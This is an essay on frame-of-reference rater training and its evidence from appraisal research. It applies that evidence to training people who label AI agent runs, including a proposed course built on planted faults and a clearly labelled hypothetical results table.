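The meta-analysis *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of rater training. A later meta-analysis, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), updated the results for frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations in the earlier analysis and 0.50 in the later one. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters on the earlier estimate and 69% on the later one.

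The lower figure is safer to use because it rests on more evidence. Even so, some of the experiments favored frame-of-reference training. Stamoulis points out that the frame-of-reference group trained longer than the others in two early experiments, and that it was the only group to practice with feedback in three of the experiments.

Roch and colleagues also found that the training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was on a measure devised by Borman, which correlates a rater's scores for different people with the expert scores, one quality at a time. A rater who scores everyone two points too low can still get a perfect correlation, because the measure ignores the distance between the rater's scores and the experts'. For agents, this kind of accuracy helps a developer see which runs were strongest on each quality, but not whether a run deserves to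 pass a fixed mark.

Gorman's experiment made a fairer comparison than most because the control group also had a 45-minute session, which covered the definitions and included a general video about appraisal. The 144 students then rated four managers, two good and two poor. Lower numbers in the table mean greater accuracy.

| Part of accuracy | Trained | Control | Variance explained by training |
|---|---|---|---|
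| Elevation | 0.61 | 0.86 | 32% |
| Differential elevation | 0.32 | 0.48 | 15% |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.24 | 0.32 | 11% |
| Differential accuracy | 0.31 | 0.42 | 17% |

On Borman's measure, where higher is better, trained students scored 1.07 and the control group 0.44.

### Less disagreement, but much the same shared error

Gorman's published averages and standard deviations also show which kind of error the training removed. The gap between a group's average rating and the expert score estimates the error that its raters share. The variance within the group estimates the individual errors that averaging can cancel. Over all 20 ratings (four managers on five qualities), the mean squared errors come to:

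| | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Individual part | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Total for one rater | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Total for the average of four raters | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Training halved the individual part of rater error and left the shared part almost unchanged. One trained rater was about as accurate as the average of two untrained ones (0.67). That is a good result for 45 minutes of training, but a developer who already averages many raters' scores would gain much less.

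The shared part stayed the same overall because the training fixed one error and introduced another. On average, the experts scored the good managers 0.93 points above the poor ones. The trained students' gap of 1.05 was much closer to this than the control group's 0.45. But the trained students were too hard on one of the poor managers. They gave him an average of 2.38, against 2.86 from the experts and 2.90 from the control group, and scored him lower than the experts did on all five qualities.

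In pooled data from four experiments of this kind, with 471 students, trained raters also distinguished good work from poor work more sharply than the control groups did, mostly because they gave the poor performer lower scores. That suits a developer who wants raters to notice faults, but part of the effect might come from the practice video, which the control groups did not have.

Gorman and Rentsch (2009) report in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* that frame-of-reference training brought raters' idea of good performance closer to the experts'. They had students and experts rate how similar 15 kinds of behaviour were, two at a time. The trained students' answers fitted the experts' pattern better than the control group's did, by 0.72 standard deviations.

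Students who fitted the expert pattern better also rated more accurately, with a correlation of .31 on Borman's measure. Part of this correlation arises because the trained group did better on both. The correlation was .25 among trained students alone and .08 in the control group. A shared idea of good work may be partly why training helps, but these correlations don't rule out other reasons.

### Explanation, practice and feedback

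Frame-of-reference training combines explanatory content, practice and feedback, and a short course may not need all three. *Rater training* tested them against a more demanding control group than usual. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The explanatory content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* similarly found that feedback without a lecture improved some types of accuracy.

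In *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, Cesare and Dickinson (1995) assigned 99 students to one of three conditions: frame-of-reference training, a course in which an expert thought aloud, or no training. The students also did zero, one or three rounds of practice. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but the number of practice rounds made no difference.

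The two results may be compatible. Even without practice rounds, the frame-of-reference course took three and a half hours, and its outline includes expert scores and a discussion for a demonstration tape, so trainees in the "no practice" group had probably seen at least one worked example. Each of the nine groups also had only 11 students, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from practice. It would be reasonable to include at least one run that raters score before they see the right answer, and to test whether further rounds, which took 30 to 45 minutes each in this experiment, are worth the time.

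### Evidence from workplaces

Most of these experiments had students rate videotapes soon after the training. Gorman cites two that waited longer. In one of them, accuracy had not clearly declined after two weeks, but an annotation project can last for months.

Field studies are scarce and often measure something other than the training's effect on ratings. *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness* (2010) studied trainees outside the laboratory, but it examined how their motivation affected what they learned and whether they earned a professional certificate. In medicine, where supervisors rate trainee doctors at work, *Workplace-based assessment* calls the results of rater training "often disappointing". It suggests that many courses explain the rating form but ignore the standards raters already hold, which frame-of-reference training is meant to address.

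Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested 42 employees and 85 students. In both groups, people who took a combined course on qualities, standards, observation and rater errors rated an office worker's tasks closest to the experts' scores. So warning raters about errors doesn't always do harm when they also learn a standard. But only 15 of the students took the course.

They also found that participants reported what had happened in a short film more accurately each time they were tested, whichever training they had received. A trainer who judged the course by before-and-after scores, without a comparison group, would have credited it with an improvement that came from taking the test again.

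### Calibration rounds and practice with AI output

Projects that label agent runs often begin with a calibration round, in which raters label the same runs and discuss their disagreements. This resembles frame-of-reference training, but the discussion mostly settles procedure, such as how to search a log and cite evidence. Without a trusted answer for each run, the discussion can bring raters closer to one another but not to a known correct label. In *LongRCA Bench*, agreement on the exact step was higher after calibration, but the runs were also different and no comparison group skipped the round, so calibration may not explain the increase.

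To measure what calibration achieves, the developer could assign half of the new raters to the calibration round and have the other half spend the same time labelling alone. Both groups would then label the same runs, for which trusted answers exist. Comparing the groups' agreement and accuracy would show whether calibration made raters more accurate or only more consistent with each other.

The closest before-and-after figures on AI output come from the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, where raters' unaided accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points between rounds. The raters took no course in that time, but they had practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams. The gain may not be due to practice, because there was no comparison group that went without practice, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Greater effort seems an unlikely explanation, because offering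 a bonus for accuracy raised unaided scores on the hard sentences only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance.

It is unclear how much practice helped majority votes. Jain and colleagues report that the majority was right 84.7% of the time before practice and 85.8% after, a much smaller gain than individual raters made. That would make sense if practice, like Gorman's training, mainly reduced errors that voting already cancels. But the two majority figures aren't directly comparable, because sentences averaged 5.5 votes in the first round and 3.61 in the later one. The same paper also gives 80.6% for the earlier majority vote, which would make the gain about five points.

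### A half-day course with planted faults

Raters could train on agent runs in which the developer has planted faults, so that the right answer doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. The following course is a proposal that nobody has tested.

The course can use the kind of session proposed earlier for testing order effects, with ten unrelated customer requests in about 50 steps. The developer makes three faulty versions of each correct session. The agent issues a refund without checking the order during request 2 in the first version, request 5 in the second and request 9 in the third. Each rater sees only one version of any session.

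| Part | Material | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and examples | Short excerpts | During discussion | 30 minutes |
| First test | 4 sessions | None | 60 minutes |
| Practice | 4 sessions | After each session | 100 minutes |
| Second test | 4 sessions | Only after the test | 60 minutes |

The first part of the training defines a root-cause step, distinguishes conduct from result, and explains what counts as a repair. *Teaching raters to see*, a paper on training in the health professions, recommends contrasting neighbouring levels of quality and separating what raters observe from what they infer. For agents, the trainer could show one excerpt where the agent opens an order and reads its date, and another where it opens the order but refunds it without using what it found. Raters first describe what the agent did, then judge how good those actions were.

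In each set of four sessions, one has an early fault, one has a fault in the middle, one has a late fault and one has no fault. Two of the four also contain a conspicuous crash that the agent repairs properly. Raters don't know how many faults to expect. If every session contained a fault, the course could teach raters to report one regardless of what they read, which would repeat the mistake of error-avoidance training.

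During practice, raters commit to an answer before the trainer reveals the planted step. The trainer then shows the evidence for it and asks each rater where they stopped looking, because telling them only that they were wrong wouldn't show them what to change. A rater who blamed the repaired crash needs to learn to check whether errors were later repaired, while one who never opened request 2 needs to search differently.

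To test the course, the developer gives half of the raters feedback during practice and lets the others rate the same sessions without it. Invented results from the second test might look like this:

| Correct verdicts on the second test | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Early fault | 70% | 45% |
| Middle fault | 70% | 60% |
| Late fault | 75% | 75% |
| No fault | 85% | 85% |

Here the feedback helped raters find early faults without making them more suspicious of clean sessions. If the figure in the last row had fallen to 60% with feedback, some of the apparent gain would come from raters reporting faults more readily. Reliably detecting the difference on early faults would take about 60 raters per group, since each rater sees only one early fault in the test. A smaller team would need to give each rater more sessions.

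Raters who score well on short sessions may still score poorly on a 200-step log where each step depends on the last. To test them on long logs, the developer can insert a fault, let the agent continue from there, and keep the runs in which the agent never repairs the damage. The final test should also include natural failures whose cause is well established, to check that raters haven't just learned to recognize planted faults.

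### When the standard itself is wrong

Frame-of-reference training depends on the assumption that the expert scores are right. In Gorman's study, three graduate students who had trained as assessors set these scores, settling their differences by discussion. They gave one manager 2.5 for confrontation. The trained students gave her an average of 3.35, and the control group gave her 3.46. Perhaps both groups missed something, or perhaps the experts were too harsh. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, but every disagreement with the experts lowers a student's accuracy score.

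Planted faults avoid much of this problem because the developer knows exactly what changed between the correct run and the faulty one. But the original run may contain another fault that nobody noticed, so the trainer should consider a rater's unexpected report before marking it wrong. Planted faults can't establish the right answer to questions such as whether an agent was too cautious. For those questions, the trainer should present the standard as the developer's choice and use disputed runs for discussion, not for scoring.

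Experts may also be unable to judge the work at all, for example when an agent writes a long proof or a large program. Raters can still train on runs whose results a computer has checked. A proof checker can reject an invalid step, and hidden tests can expose a broken function, even if no one on the team would have spotted the problem by reading. But this training covers only the faults that such checks detect, and raters' skill in finding those may not help them notice a misleading summary or an unsafe shortcut.

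Agents also change faster than training material, so the examples in a course can go out of date, as the anchors on a form can. The definitions should last longer, since "acts on an unchecked fact" describes faults in both old and new agents. Developers can plant the same kinds of fault in runs by each new agent and give raters a short retest. If accuracy drops, the examples need replacing. Planted faults can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so someone still has to read a sample of real runs without a list of faults to look for.

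The most serious objection to training is that it can spread a mistake to every rater. The hypothetical raters in the discussion of averaging had a shared error of 0.4 and an individual error of 0.8. Suppose a course that teaches a slightly wrong standard halves the individual part of their squared error but raises their shared error to 0.6.

| Mean squared error | Before the course | After the course |
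|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Average of four raters | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The course looks like a success because each rater has become more accurate and they agree more, but it has made the average of four raters, which the developer uses, less accurate. An agent trained on these ratings would learn the wrong standard more consistently than before.

If the course teaches raters a shared error, a developer can catch it only by checking their ratings against answers that don't come from the people who wrote the course. Planted faults and checkable outcomes can provide those answers, as long as someone outside the training team chooses the test runs. It also helps to keep a few raters untrained and compare their average rating with the trained raters' average on the same runs. If the averages differ, the developer should look at the runs again before deciding that the untrained raters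 are wrong.
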